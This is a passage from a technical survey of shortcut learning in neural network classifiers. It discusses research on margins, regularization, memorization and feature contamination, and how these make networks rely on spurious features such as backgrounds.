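The same geometry can make a network fail because of a property unrelated to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of the training pictures bluish and 0.1% greenish, regardless of the animal. The network's accuracy fell by about 20% or more on greenish test pictures.

The tint moved the picture between the blue and green channels. The sum of the two channels shows the animal the same way regardless of tint. Their difference also shows the animal, but as a positive image in bluish pictures and a negative in greenish ones. A classifier that learns to recognize cats from the difference is therefore right on nearly all of the training set but unreliable on about 20 greenish pictures. This makes the difference a shortcut, even though the color itself doesn't predict the animal. The failure on greenish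 pictures was smaller when they made up 10% of the training set.

In another experiment, they drew a line in the third color channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, and made it brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least about 27%. When they erased the photograph from that channel and left only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. The network had evidently learned to use the faint copy of the photograph in that channel, and the brighter line interfered with it.

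These experiments are direct evidence that a network can come to depend on a nuisance feature even when the data contains no ordinary shortcut. The line's brightness never varied in training, so it could not have predicted anything, but the network still came to depend on it because it shared a channel with useful information.

### Statistical skew: the early preference fades slowly

A classifier can also rely on the shortcut when the max-margin classifier does not, because training stops before it gets there. In the four-point dataset one can calculate how slowly it converges. Nagarajan and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss with the similar loss exp(−margin), start from zero weights and take very small steps. At training time t the solution is

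w_core + w_short = ln(1 + 2pt),
w_core − w_short = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The top line is the margin of the majority examples and the bottom line that of the minority. For p = 0.95 this gives:

| Training time t | w_core | w_short | w_short / w_core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

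The weight on the shortcut rises toward ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 here, and never falls. The core weight eventually outgrows it, but grows only like the logarithm of the training time t, so bringing the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight down to 0.01 would take a training time of about 10⁶⁴. With the squared loss, by contrast, the unwanted part of the shortcut's weight decays exponentially. If p = 0.5, the shortcut's weight is zero throughout training.

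A classifier with a ratio of 0.37 still labels all four training points correctly, but it fails if the test data contain weaker core features or stronger shortcuts. For example, it labels a cow on sand "camel" if the cow's core feature is below 0.37, or if the cow is ordinary but the sand is 2.7 times as vivid as in the training pictures.

Duplicating a picture does not change the max-margin classifier, so Nagarajan and colleagues used duplicates to test for statistical skew alone. They made ten copies of each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, one with each line pattern, so that the patterns carried no information about the class. They then built a second training set by adding 405,000 duplicates of pictures whose pattern matched their class, which raised the agreement rate to about 90%. The network trained on the second set was more vulnerable to changes in the lines. A similar experiment with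 handwritten digits gave the same result.

The network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust either. That set has neither skew, so Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that neural networks also fail for other reasons. For the easy tasks in their paper, they prove that a linear classifier does not rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent.

### The case against large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for large margins is itself the problem, so reaching the max-margin classifier faster would not solve it. They use the four-point dataset with a stronger shortcut and added noise. Each input contains the core feature ±1, a shortcut ±10 and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label.

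A linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time (p = 0.9), then tested on data where it agreed only 10% of the time (p = 0.1). It reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% at test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹, so incomplete training does not explain the low test accuracy. On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. It had used the shortcut to fit the majority of training examples, where the shortcut matched the label, and had fit the rest using the noise in each example.

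A rough calculation shows why relying on the shortcut takes smaller weights than using the core feature. Take 1,000 pictures, 5 of them in the minority, with 400 noise features and a shortcut of ±10. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1. A weight of 0.25 on the shortcut moves every score by 2.5, in the right direction for the majority and the wrong one for the minority. The classifier must then raise the scores of the 5 minority pictures by 3.5. It can do this by setting its noise weights to a scaled sum of those pictures' noise patterns, each multiplied by the sign of its label. These weights match the noise in the 5 pictures closely and the noise in other pictures only by chance. The squared noise weights add up to about 3.5² × 5/400 ≈ 0.15, and the scores of the other pictures shift by only about 0.4. The total squared weight is about 0.22, compared with 1 for the core feature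 alone. A new cow on sand gets almost no correction from the noise weights, so it scores around −2.5 and is misclassified.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the minority is under a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is strong enough, then with high probability the max-margin classifier responds more to the shortcut than to the core feature. Its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples, so shortcut reliance doesn't require the excess parameters that many researchers had blamed for it.

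They also point out that a positive weight on the shortcut does not by itself cause errors, which is a weakness in the geometric argument of Nagarajan and colleagues. For example, the classifier with weights 1.6 and 0.6 fails only on the half-hidden cows.

In this setting, the shortcut makes the classifier respond to more irrelevant features. Without the shortcut in the last example, no combination of the 400 noise features can raise the margins of all 1,000 pictures at once, except with negligible probability. Any weight on the noise would lower some margin and require a larger core weight, so the max-margin classifier gives the noise a weight of exactly zero. With the shortcut, the noise becomes useful because it can offset the shortcut's mistakes. Noise is useless without the shortcut only when noise features are scarce. With more noise features than pictures, a classifier can lower its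 total weight by using noise even if there is no shortcut.

Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. They prove that, when there are fewer weights than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every example in their dataset the same margin is the one that uses the core feature alone. They test four loss functions that discourage margins beyond a certain size, including the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues introduced against gradient starvation. On Waterbirds, the four losses reached worst-group accuracies between 75.9% and 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy. Margins therefore probably matter in real networks, but networks trained with these losses still misclassified at least 19.5% of the worst group.

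### Shortcuts without a preference for large margins

Lim and colleagues argue that large margins can't be the only cause, because shortcuts also dominate under the squared loss, which penalizes scores above 1 as well as scores below it. They calculate the best linear classifier for unlimited data from clusters such as cows on grass and cows on sand, so neither a small sample nor stopping training early can explain why the classifier relies on the shortcut.

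Suppose the centers of the clusters are perpendicular to one another. Each cluster then has its own direction, and the least-squares weight on a direction is the average of label times feature, divided by the average of the squared feature. For a cluster that contains a share π of the data and has its center at distance m from the origin, the weight has the size

w = πm / (S + πm²),

where S is the average variance within the clusters. With m = 1, this is also the size of the score that the classifier gives to a typical picture in the cluster. An agreement rate of 0.9 could correspond to two large clusters with π = 0.45 and two small ones with π = 0.05:

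| Variance S | Weight, large cluster | Weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the pictures within each cluster are nearly identical, the classifier can give every cluster its full score of 1, and cluster size hardly matters. If the pictures vary, any weight the classifier puts on one cluster's direction also adds random variation to the scores of all the other pictures. This harm is the same for every direction, but the benefit is proportional to the cluster's size, π, so the classifier gives the small cluster less weight.

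At S = 0.5 the clusters overlap so much that no classifier could get every label right, which breaks the premise of the puzzle. The middle row comes closer to meeting that premise because its clusters are almost completely separate, but the formula implies that the classifier still mislabels about 3% of the small clusters and 0.1% of the large ones. This supports Lim and colleagues, although the effect is much smaller than in the top row.

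They also prove that controlling the margin doesn't remove the imbalance. As the penalty on large scores grows without limit, the ratios between the weights under the cross-entropy loss approach those under the squared loss. A strong penalty pushes all scores toward zero, where the cross-entropy loss gives every example the same gradient weight of one half, so large clusters count in proportion to their size. With the squared loss, the penalty shrinks all weights equally and doesn't change any decisions.

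Puli and Lim's theorems are consistent because they assume different data. In Puli and colleagues' dataset, the core feature is exactly +1 or −1 in every example, so equal margins are possible. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction varies from picture to picture, so no linear classifier can give all pictures the same margin. Real cows also vary, so Lim and colleagues' assumption is more realistic on this point.

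The proofs cover only linear networks. For networks with *ReLU* units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, the evidence is experimental. When a small ReLU network was trained on four clusters in the plane, its boundary shifted with the cluster sizes if the variance was large but not if it was tiny, as the formula predicts. Another small ReLU network, trained on a version of Colored MNIST with p = 0.95, reached about 92% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with over 98% for one trained on the original digits. The drop in accuracy was about the same with the cross-entropy loss, the squared loss and the penalty on large scores.

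The evidence from ResNet-18, a pretrained image network, is weaker. Under all three losses, its predictions on Waterbirds matched the shortcut label in about 83% of test pictures and the true label in about 82%. On CelebA the figures were about 95.3% and 95.1%. These gaps are small, and the Waterbirds shortcut label, "waterbird on water" against everything else, also contains the core feature. The reliance on the shortcut is clearer in the group results, where the network recognized 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of waterbirds on land.

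The starting weights, which the formula does not include, also matter. On pictures of cats and dogs where fur color was the shortcut, ResNet-18 relied mainly on color when it started from random weights and mainly on the animal when it started from pretrained weights.

### Regularization and excess parameters

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study features that consist of many numbers, such as all the pixels of a background. To measure reliance, they combine the background of one picture with the foreground of an unrelated one, for instance a truck in front of the blue water from a picture of a boat. They define

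C = Cov( s(x̃_core, x_short), y ),

where y is the label of the picture that supplied the background and x̃_core is the unrelated foreground. If the model ignores backgrounds, C is zero. If C is positive, the blue water pushes the output toward "boat".

Their main theorem concerns linear regression with the squared loss and *ridge regularization*, which is another name for weight decay, with λ as the strength of the penalty. The label depends only on the core feature, plus some random noise. Without a penalty, and with more examples than weights, C is zero on average, because least squares then recovers the true weights up to random error. A penalty makes C positive. The running example shows how, if both features take the values ±1, the correlation between them is 0.9 (p = 0.95) and data are unlimited:

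| Penalty λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut / core | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Because the penalty applies to squared weights, spreading a response over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. C falls again at large penalties, but only because the whole output shrinks. The ratio of the two weights, which determines a classifier's decisions, keeps rising toward 0.9. C is therefore a poor measure of reliance on the shortcut when the penalty is strong.

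Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay as a remedy for statistical skew, which seems to conflict with this, but they study a different case. They assume data whose max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, so a weak penalty helps by speeding up convergence to that classifier. In the regression problem, the solution without a penalty is already correct.

Bombari and Mondelli bound C in terms of how easy the shortcut is and how closely it follows the core feature. They measure ease by the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance matrix, which is large if the background varies mostly in a few strong patterns. In the running example, making the landscape three times as strong raises C from 0.20 to 0.27 at λ = 0.1. Bombari and Mondelli tested this on CIFAR-10 boats and trucks by whitening the backgrounds, which evens out their variation, and C fell along with the largest eigenvalue.

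A penalty usually improves accuracy on data like the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples and a core feature whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes λ on ordinary held-out data will therefore choose a model that uses the background.

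Excess parameters can have the same effect as a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli analyze a network with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights stay random and only the output weights are trained. If it has many more hidden units than training examples, its predictions approach those of a linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the network is trained without one. The nonlinear part of the hidden layer makes each picture more similar to itself but not to other pictures, and a ridge penalty enters the equations in the same way. With 800 input numbers and 2,000 examples, the equivalent ridge penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh activation and about 0.005 for a nearly linear one. C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation.

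The theorem applies only when hidden units already far outnumber examples. Beyond that point, the hidden penalty depends on the activation and on the ratio of input size to examples, not on the number of units, so the theorem does not imply that reliance keeps growing with the size of the network. Bombari and Mondelli also found substantial reliance with little or no penalty in an ordinary two-layer network, where both layers train, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

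A classifier can also rely on the shortcut without having excess parameters. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues had 300 weights for 1,000 examples and still failed. Training with the squared loss and no penalty on the same data would have produced a classifier that uses only the core feature, because that is the only linear classifier that fits every label exactly. The failure on that dataset therefore comes from the cross-entropy loss, whereas the clusters of Lim and colleagues cause a failure under the squared loss too.

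## Theory of irrelevant features: how they enter the network's weights

Theorists have described three processes that could make a network respond to nuisance features such as the landscape, the brightness of the sky or a twig in one particular picture. The network can keep a shortcut after learning the core feature, memorize the pictures that the shortcut gets wrong, or pick up background features because its neurons fire mostly for one class. Memorization and the last process can also happen without a shortcut.

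### Learned shortcuts persist

The slowdown factor 4p(1 − p) applies at the moment when a network has learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues also analyze what happens to the shortcut as the network goes on to learn the core feature. Suppose the core part of the network contributes γ_c to the score, always in the correct direction, and the shortcut part contributes γ_s in the direction that the landscape indicates. A majority picture then has a margin of γ_c + γ_s and a minority picture a margin of γ_c − γ_s, so the average loss is

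L = −p · ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − p) · ln φ(γ_c − γ_s),

where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a score into a probability.

At γ_s = 0 every picture has the same gradient weight, 1 − φ(γ_c), and the slope of the loss with respect to γ_s is −(2p − 1)(1 − φ(γ_c)). This is negative whenever p is above one half and γ_c is finite. Some reliance on the landscape therefore always lowers the loss, however confidently the network already uses the animal. Setting the slope to zero gives the best shortcut contribution for each core margin:

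| Core margin γ_c | Best γ_s at p = 0.95 | Best γ_s at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.20 |

In Qiu and colleagues' equation, the best γ_s approaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), half its starting value, as γ_c grows without limit. The shortcut weight in Nagarajan and colleagues' linear example rises toward the same number. Qiu and colleagues write that the best γ_s goes to zero, but in their equation only the shortcut's share of the score does. At a core margin of 10 and p = 0.95, the shortcut supplies about 13% of a majority picture's score.

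Qiu and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on a four-entry shortcut parity and a ten-entry core parity. At high agreement rates, the shortcut stayed decodable and the total weight on the shortcut neurons stayed high, even after long training and with a weight penalty. At an agreement rate p of about 0.6, both decodability and total weight fell as the network learned the core feature. This difference is plausible given the table, where the best shortcut contribution at p = 0.6 is small from the start. But the best contribution halves at both agreement rates, so the loss function alone doesn't explain why the network kept one shortcut and lost the other.

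Part of the reason may be that neurons specialize. Most neurons in these networks ended up with large weights either on the shortcut entries or on the core entries. Qiu and colleagues show that once a neuron's shortcut weights are large enough compared with its core weights, it no longer receives any gradient toward the core feature. Such neurons take up some of the network's capacity, so a small network may have too few other neurons left to learn the core feature at all.

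Persistence keeps the shortcut's own directions in the nuisance feature space. It doesn't account for responses to brightness or twigs.

### Memorizing the pictures that the shortcut gets wrong

Qiu and colleagues trained their networks mainly on an endless supply of new examples, so memorizing them didn't help. With a fixed training set, a network can fit the minority pictures by their accidental details. This is the most direct link between shortcuts and a larger nuisance feature space. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) worked out when a linear classifier fits minority examples this way.

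The theory models each picture as a core feature, a shortcut and N noise features unrelated to everything else. Each picture's noise vector has a squared length of about σ², however large N is. When N is much larger than the number of pictures, the noise vectors of any two pictures are almost perpendicular. Adding one picture's noise vector, multiplied by m/σ², to the weights then raises that picture's score by m and barely changes the others. This increases the sum of squared weights by m²/σ².

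The max-margin classifier has the smallest squared weights, so it favors features that leave little to memorize. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorize the minority. One that relies on the core feature has to memorize a fixed share of all the pictures, but only because Sagawa and colleagues make that feature noisy, as if some cows looked rather like camels. They prove that the squared weights grow in proportion to the size of the minority if the classifier uses only the shortcut, and to the size of the whole training set if it uses only the core feature.

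Their main theorem covers every combination of the features. If the shortcut agrees with the label in at least 99.95% of examples and is nearly free of noise, the core feature is noisy, and there are enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. If there are no noise features to use for memorization and training gives every group equal weight, the worst-group error can be below one quarter. The theorem's conditions are extreme, since it also requires at least 100 minority examples and therefore more than 200,000 in total.

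A rough calculation shows the same tendency in a milder case. Take 1,000 pictures with p = 0.95, an exact shortcut of ±1, a core feature of ±1 plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and noise lists of squared length 1. The classifiers with the smallest weights are:

| Features available besides noise | Squared weight on noise | Error on new minority pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Core only | about 460 | 16% |
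| Shortcut only | about 190 | 100% |
| Both | about 140 | 78% |

The minority pictures are only 5% of the data, but they account for about three quarters of the noise weight when both the core and shortcut features are available. The total noise weight is less than a third of what it would be without the shortcut. The shortcut makes this classifier memorize less overall, but concentrates the memorization on the minority.

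In Puli and colleagues' dataset, the core feature predicted the label perfectly, and the network had a use for noise only because the shortcut was strong. So a shortcut can increase or decrease total memorization, depending on how well the core feature alone fits the training data. Real core features probably fall somewhere between fitting perfectly and fitting poorly, because some cows are half hidden and some labels are wrong.

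It is also unclear how many directions memorization adds. A linear classifier sums all the memorized noise lists into one weight vector, so it responds to thousands of noise features through a single direction. A network with many neurons could spread the lists over as many directions as there are memorized pictures, but the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

### Model size and the role of noise

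Small models can't memorize much, so Sagawa and colleagues varied model size while giving each group equal weight in training. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst training group and 25.6% of the worst test group. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture misclassified more than 60% of the worst test group. On Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit the training data perfectly.

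With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size, so increasing the size mainly removed the benefit of weighting the groups equally. This fits the theory, because the max-margin classifier is the same whether or not minority examples get more weight.

Sagawa and colleagues ran a control experiment with 3,000 artificial examples to separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the noise. With the shortcut present, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, and the error of very large models leveled off at around 55%. When they replaced the shortcut with noise centered on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. The large models could memorize in both cases, so the harm came from combining memorization with a shortcut.

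In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested whether a shortcut does lasting harm on its own by removing the noise features. They used p = 0.9 and made the shortcut five times as strong. Without noise features, the model learned the shortcut first but later shifted its decision boundary to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. With noise features, it memorized the minority examples, reached zero training error and never made that shift.

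They also give a theorem in which a linear classifier with noise features fits the whole training set but predicts the shortcut's value on every new example. The theorem requires p to be only slightly above one half. It also requires the number of noise features to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples, but this can't be sufficient. A linear classifier with far fewer weights than examples performs about equally well on training examples and new ones from the same distribution, so it could not fit every training example and still fail on a fixed share of new ones. The result presumably needs roughly as many noise features as examples.

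Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorization in a network trained on Waterbirds. They estimated how much the probability the network gives a training picture's correct label would fall if that picture were left out of the training set. The fall was larger for minority pictures, such as waterbirds on land. Fazla and Hashemi use a proxy that takes less computation, a picture's total loss over training. It is weaker evidence of memorization because minority pictures have high early losses even if the network memorizes nothing.

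Memorization doesn't always replace the core feature. In a regression task without a shortcut, Bayat and colleagues added random errors to the target values, so the true rule alone could not fit them. When the noise features were weak, the model learned the rule and used those features only to fit the leftover errors. When the noise features were ten times as strong, the model learned the rule only partly and used them to fit much of the rest. Incorrect labels can therefore also make a model respond to irrelevant details, and strong irrelevant details can crowd out the core feature even without a shortcut.

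### Chance correlations in high dimensions

In a finite training set, irrelevant inputs correlate slightly with the label by chance, and with many inputs these small correlations add up. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, calculate their combined size. Let b_i be the list of d independent noise inputs in example i, each with mean zero and variance σ², and let c be the average of label times noise over n examples:

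c = (1/n) Σ y_i b_i.

Each entry of c has an expected value of zero, but the expected squared length of c is dσ²/n. With d = 10,000 inputs of unit variance and n = 1,000 examples, that is 10, so c has a length of about 3.2.

Suppose a classifier uses c as its weights. The score of training example j is

c · b_j = y_j |b_j|²/n + (1/n) Σ_{i≠j} y_i b_i · b_j.

The first term comes from the example's own contribution to c. It is about 10,000/1,000 = 10 and always points toward the correct label. The second term comes from the other examples and is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 3.2. A new example has only the random term. These weights therefore classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly but only half of new ones.

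In a linear classifier with zero initial weights, gradient descent starts in this direction, because its first step on the noise weights is proportional to c. More data weakens the effect. With 100,000 examples, the term from the example's own noise falls to 0.1 and the random term to about 0.3, so the same weights would classify only about 62% of the training examples correctly.

This calculation does not involve a shortcut, but one can work out how a shortcut would change the result. The expected squared length of the noise gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared gradient weights. In the running example, this sum falls from 250 to 47.5 once the network has learned the shortcut, so the noise gradient's length falls to 44% of its initial value, while the core gradient falls to 19%. The shortcut thus reduces the push toward chance correlations but more than doubles it relative to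 the push toward the core feature. The 50 minority pictures now supply 95% of the noise gradient's expected squared length, up from 5% at the start.

### Freezing the irrelevant weights

Zhang and Liu's experiments separate shortcuts from independent nuisance inputs. One of their tasks has no shortcut. Of its 3,124 inputs, 80 carry information about the label, 320 encode relations irrelevant to it, and 2,724 are noise. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 8,192 examples. Half the examples belonged to the hardest group, in which the simpler parts of the rule give no information about the label. On new examples from this group, the network was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, under all twenty optimizer configurations they tried.

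They then froze the first-layer weights on the nuisance inputs at their random starting values, so the network still received these inputs but could no longer adapt to them. Accuracy on the hardest group rose to 68–71% for the three main optimizers. When they instead trained the network normally and blanked out the nuisance inputs only at test time, accuracy stayed near 50%. The nuisance inputs had evidently interfered with training, not just with the finished network's output.

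Freezing also reduced the number of trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, which may explain part of the gain. Zhang and Liu ran no control with an equal number of trainable weights elsewhere. However, freezing only the weights on the plain noise inputs cut the number of trainable weights by 87% without raising accuracy, so the smaller number is probably not the whole explanation.

Another task had a weak shortcut that agreed with the label in about 65% of training examples. Each example followed one of three rules, and the rarest rule applied to 10% of them. Freezing the weights on the plain noise, while leaving the shortcut available, raised accuracy on the rarest rule from 56% to 85% with momentum gradient descent and from 56% to 89% with the Adam optimizer. In this task, the noise hindered learning the rare examples much more than the shortcut did.

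In these results, adapting to irrelevant inputs keeps the network from learning the core feature, even when there is no shortcut. The memorization of minority pictures suggested the opposite direction of cause, in which a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature and thereby makes noise useful.

### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, describe how irrelevant features can enter a network's weights without a shortcut or memorization. In their data, the core features determine the label. The background features are independent of the label and lie in directions perpendicular to the core features. Each background feature has a strength z_j between 0 and 1, whatever the class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, and it trains on fresh random batches, so memorizing single examples doesn't help.

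Each neuron's output weight makes it count toward one class, for example "cow". During training, the push on its weight for background feature j is proportional to

E[ (1{y = cow} − 1{y = camel}) · 1{w · x ≥ 0} · z_j ],

where E is the average over the data, w is the neuron's weight vector, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The middle factor is there because a ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it.

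Suppose feature j is the brightness of the sky, which averages 0.5 for both cows and camels. If the neuron is active for half of the cows and half of the camels, the two classes cancel and the push is zero. As the neuron learns to recognize cows, it might become active for 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels. If brightness has little influence on when the neuron is active, the expression is now ½(0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2. The weight on brightness grows, although brightness doesn't help tell cows from camels.

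Zhang and colleagues prove four results about this setting. After enough training, a constant share of the neurons are active for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other. These neurons build up weights on both the core and background features, even with weight decay. The loss approaches zero on data like the training data but stays large when the background features change at test time. If the network is linear, with no ReLU units, its weights on the background features stay close to their tiny starting values.

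A linear neuron, by contrast, learns from every example, so the middle factor disappears from the expression and the updates from cow examples cancel those from camel examples throughout training. Theories based on linear classifiers or linearized networks can therefore miss this process completely.

Contamination could make a network respond to many irrelevant features without adding many directions to its weights. As long as no single background feature has much influence on when a neuron is active, training pushes the neuron's weights toward each feature in proportion to that feature's average strength. This adds the same average background to the weights of every affected neuron. To a first approximation, that background is a single direction combining all the background features, though smaller effects could separate them.

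### Testing the assumptions

The argument requires background features with a nonzero average. If brightness varied equally above and below zero, the main term in the expression would vanish. This limits the argument, since practitioners usually subtract the average from an image's pixels before training. However, ReLU units never produce negative outputs, so the later layers of a deep network receive features with positive averages even if the pixels are centered.

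A background with a fixed average can also substitute for a constant term, which the neurons in the theorem lack. But Zhang and colleagues found contamination even in simulations where the neurons had trainable constants. They also found it with smooth activation functions, with a different optimizer, and with core features nonlinearly related to the label.

The test data are also extreme, because all the background features reverse together, from between 0 and 1 in training to between −1 and 0 at test time. In the theorem, the combined weight on the background is large but spread over many features, so reversing just one would have little effect. Real changes such as new lighting can shift many features at once, but few would reverse them all.

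The line that Nagarajan and colleagues drew in the third color channel had a nonzero average and was unrelated to the label, so it gives some evidence about single features. If one such feature strongly contaminated the weights, brightening the line should have reduced accuracy even with the photograph erased from that channel, but it did not.

Zhang and colleagues put a brick-red border around every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, trained a 32-layer network on the results, and visualized what its filters responded to. The visualizations differed clearly in color from those of a network trained on the original pictures. This suggests that the network had learned the border, but the visualizations don't show how much its predictions depended on it.

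In trained deep networks, Zhang and colleagues also found that most neurons were rarely active for most classes and often active for only a few, as the theory requires. But this pattern was already present at random initialization in the later parts of one network and in every part of another, so training doesn't always create it.

### Students that copy a robust network

Zhang and colleagues tested whether bad training targets cause failures on unfamiliar data by giving networks very good targets. The targets came from CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that were trained on a huge collection of captioned images and remain unusually accurate when the type of image changes. For each CLIP model, they trained a student network with the same architecture and random starting weights to reproduce the model's internal representations of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.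 They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and tested it on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions.

| Architecture | ImageNet: CLIP | ImageNet: student | Shifted sets: CLIP | Shifted sets: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50x16, a larger version | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
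| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The students did better on the shifted sets than ordinary networks with similar ImageNet accuracy, but they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. The two ResNet students in the table nearly matched CLIP on ImageNet, so poor copying probably doesn't explain their losses on the shifted sets. The transformer student, however, scored almost six points below CLIP on ImageNet. On a wildlife dataset and a dataset of different drawing styles, the students also did much worse than their teachers on familiar data, so those results are weaker evidence.

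Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the gap, because any shortcut in CLIP's representations should affect teacher and student about equally. But the student could also learn its own shortcuts for copying the teacher. If CLIP represents a cow by its shape, and most ImageNet cows stand on grass, a student could partly reproduce that representation by detecting grass. It would match CLIP on ImageNet but fail on a sketch of a cow. The student also trained on far fewer and less varied pictures than CLIP. The experiment therefore shows that good training targets aren't enough for robustness, but not that contamination causes the remaining gap.

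Zhang and colleagues conjecture that CLIP's varied training data leave irrelevant features in its representations but make them linear, so that they no longer interfere with the core features. They tested this on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A linear classifier identified a picture's style from the representations of two CLIP models with errors of 0.06% and 0.19%, compared with 1.02% for a network trained in the ordinary way. In a separate test with sketches as the unfamiliar style, the CLIP models recognized the objects in 92% and 86% of the sketches, and the ordinary network in 76%. The style was thus slightly easier to read from the more robust networks, so a network can encode an irrelevant feature very clearly and still recognize objects well when that feature changes.

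## Experiments with constructed data: which feature a network chooses

Researchers who construct their own data can set how well each feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. They also know which feature the network should use, so they can measure how far its choice departs from the right one. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how well the grass predicts "cow" or how easily a network can extract it.

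### Digits stacked on photographs

The best-known early experiment uses the original domino images, in which both halves always match the label. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with a random one left the networks' output scores essentially unchanged, while replacing the digit with a random one shuffled the scores between the classes. Shah and colleagues also searched for one small pattern of pixel changes that would ruin a network's accuracy when added to every image. For one of the networks, 99.3% of that pattern fell on the digit half.

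The photographs were informative, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying them alone. That is still below 100%, so for these networks the digit was the better predictor as well as the easier one, and ignoring the photograph did not lower their accuracy on data like the training data. The photograph may still have been decodable from the networks' internal representations.

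A second experiment by Shah and colleagues is a cleaner test because its easy feature is the worse predictor. Each input is a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separates the classes with only 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 determines the label exactly, but the two classes alternate in seven bands along its range, so a classifier needs six thresholds to use it. Small networks trained without the first number learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Networks trained with it reached only about 95% on new examples from the training distribution, and their accuracy dropped to 50% when the researchers randomized the first number. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

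Five of the six networks classified at least 99.5% of their training examples correctly, but only about 95% of new ones. To fit most of the training examples that the easy feature left ambiguous, they must have used details that didn't carry over to new examples, even though 49 features that would have carried over were available. This looks like the memorization that Sagawa and colleagues analyzed in linear classifiers.

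Shah and colleagues also prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer. One input is simple, one has three bands, and the rest are noise. The simple and banded inputs each predict every label. After a few training steps on plentiful data, the weight on the simple input exceeds the weight on the banded one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The combined weight on the noise inputs is also comparatively small. So a network can learn an easy feature that fits every label without relying much on irrelevant features, at least in the first few steps. In the 95% experiment, by contrast, the easy feature left some examples unexplained, and the networks could reduce their training error by memorizing those examples.

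### Color, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked what a network represents when several features of an image are equally useful. They drew objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, trained two image networks on them, and measured how well they could decode each feature from the upper layers.

When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented color much better. When shape and texture both did, the networks represented shape better. The untrained networks already represented the three features in this order, with color best and texture worst. The feature represented less well was sometimes less decodable after training than before, even though it predicted every label.

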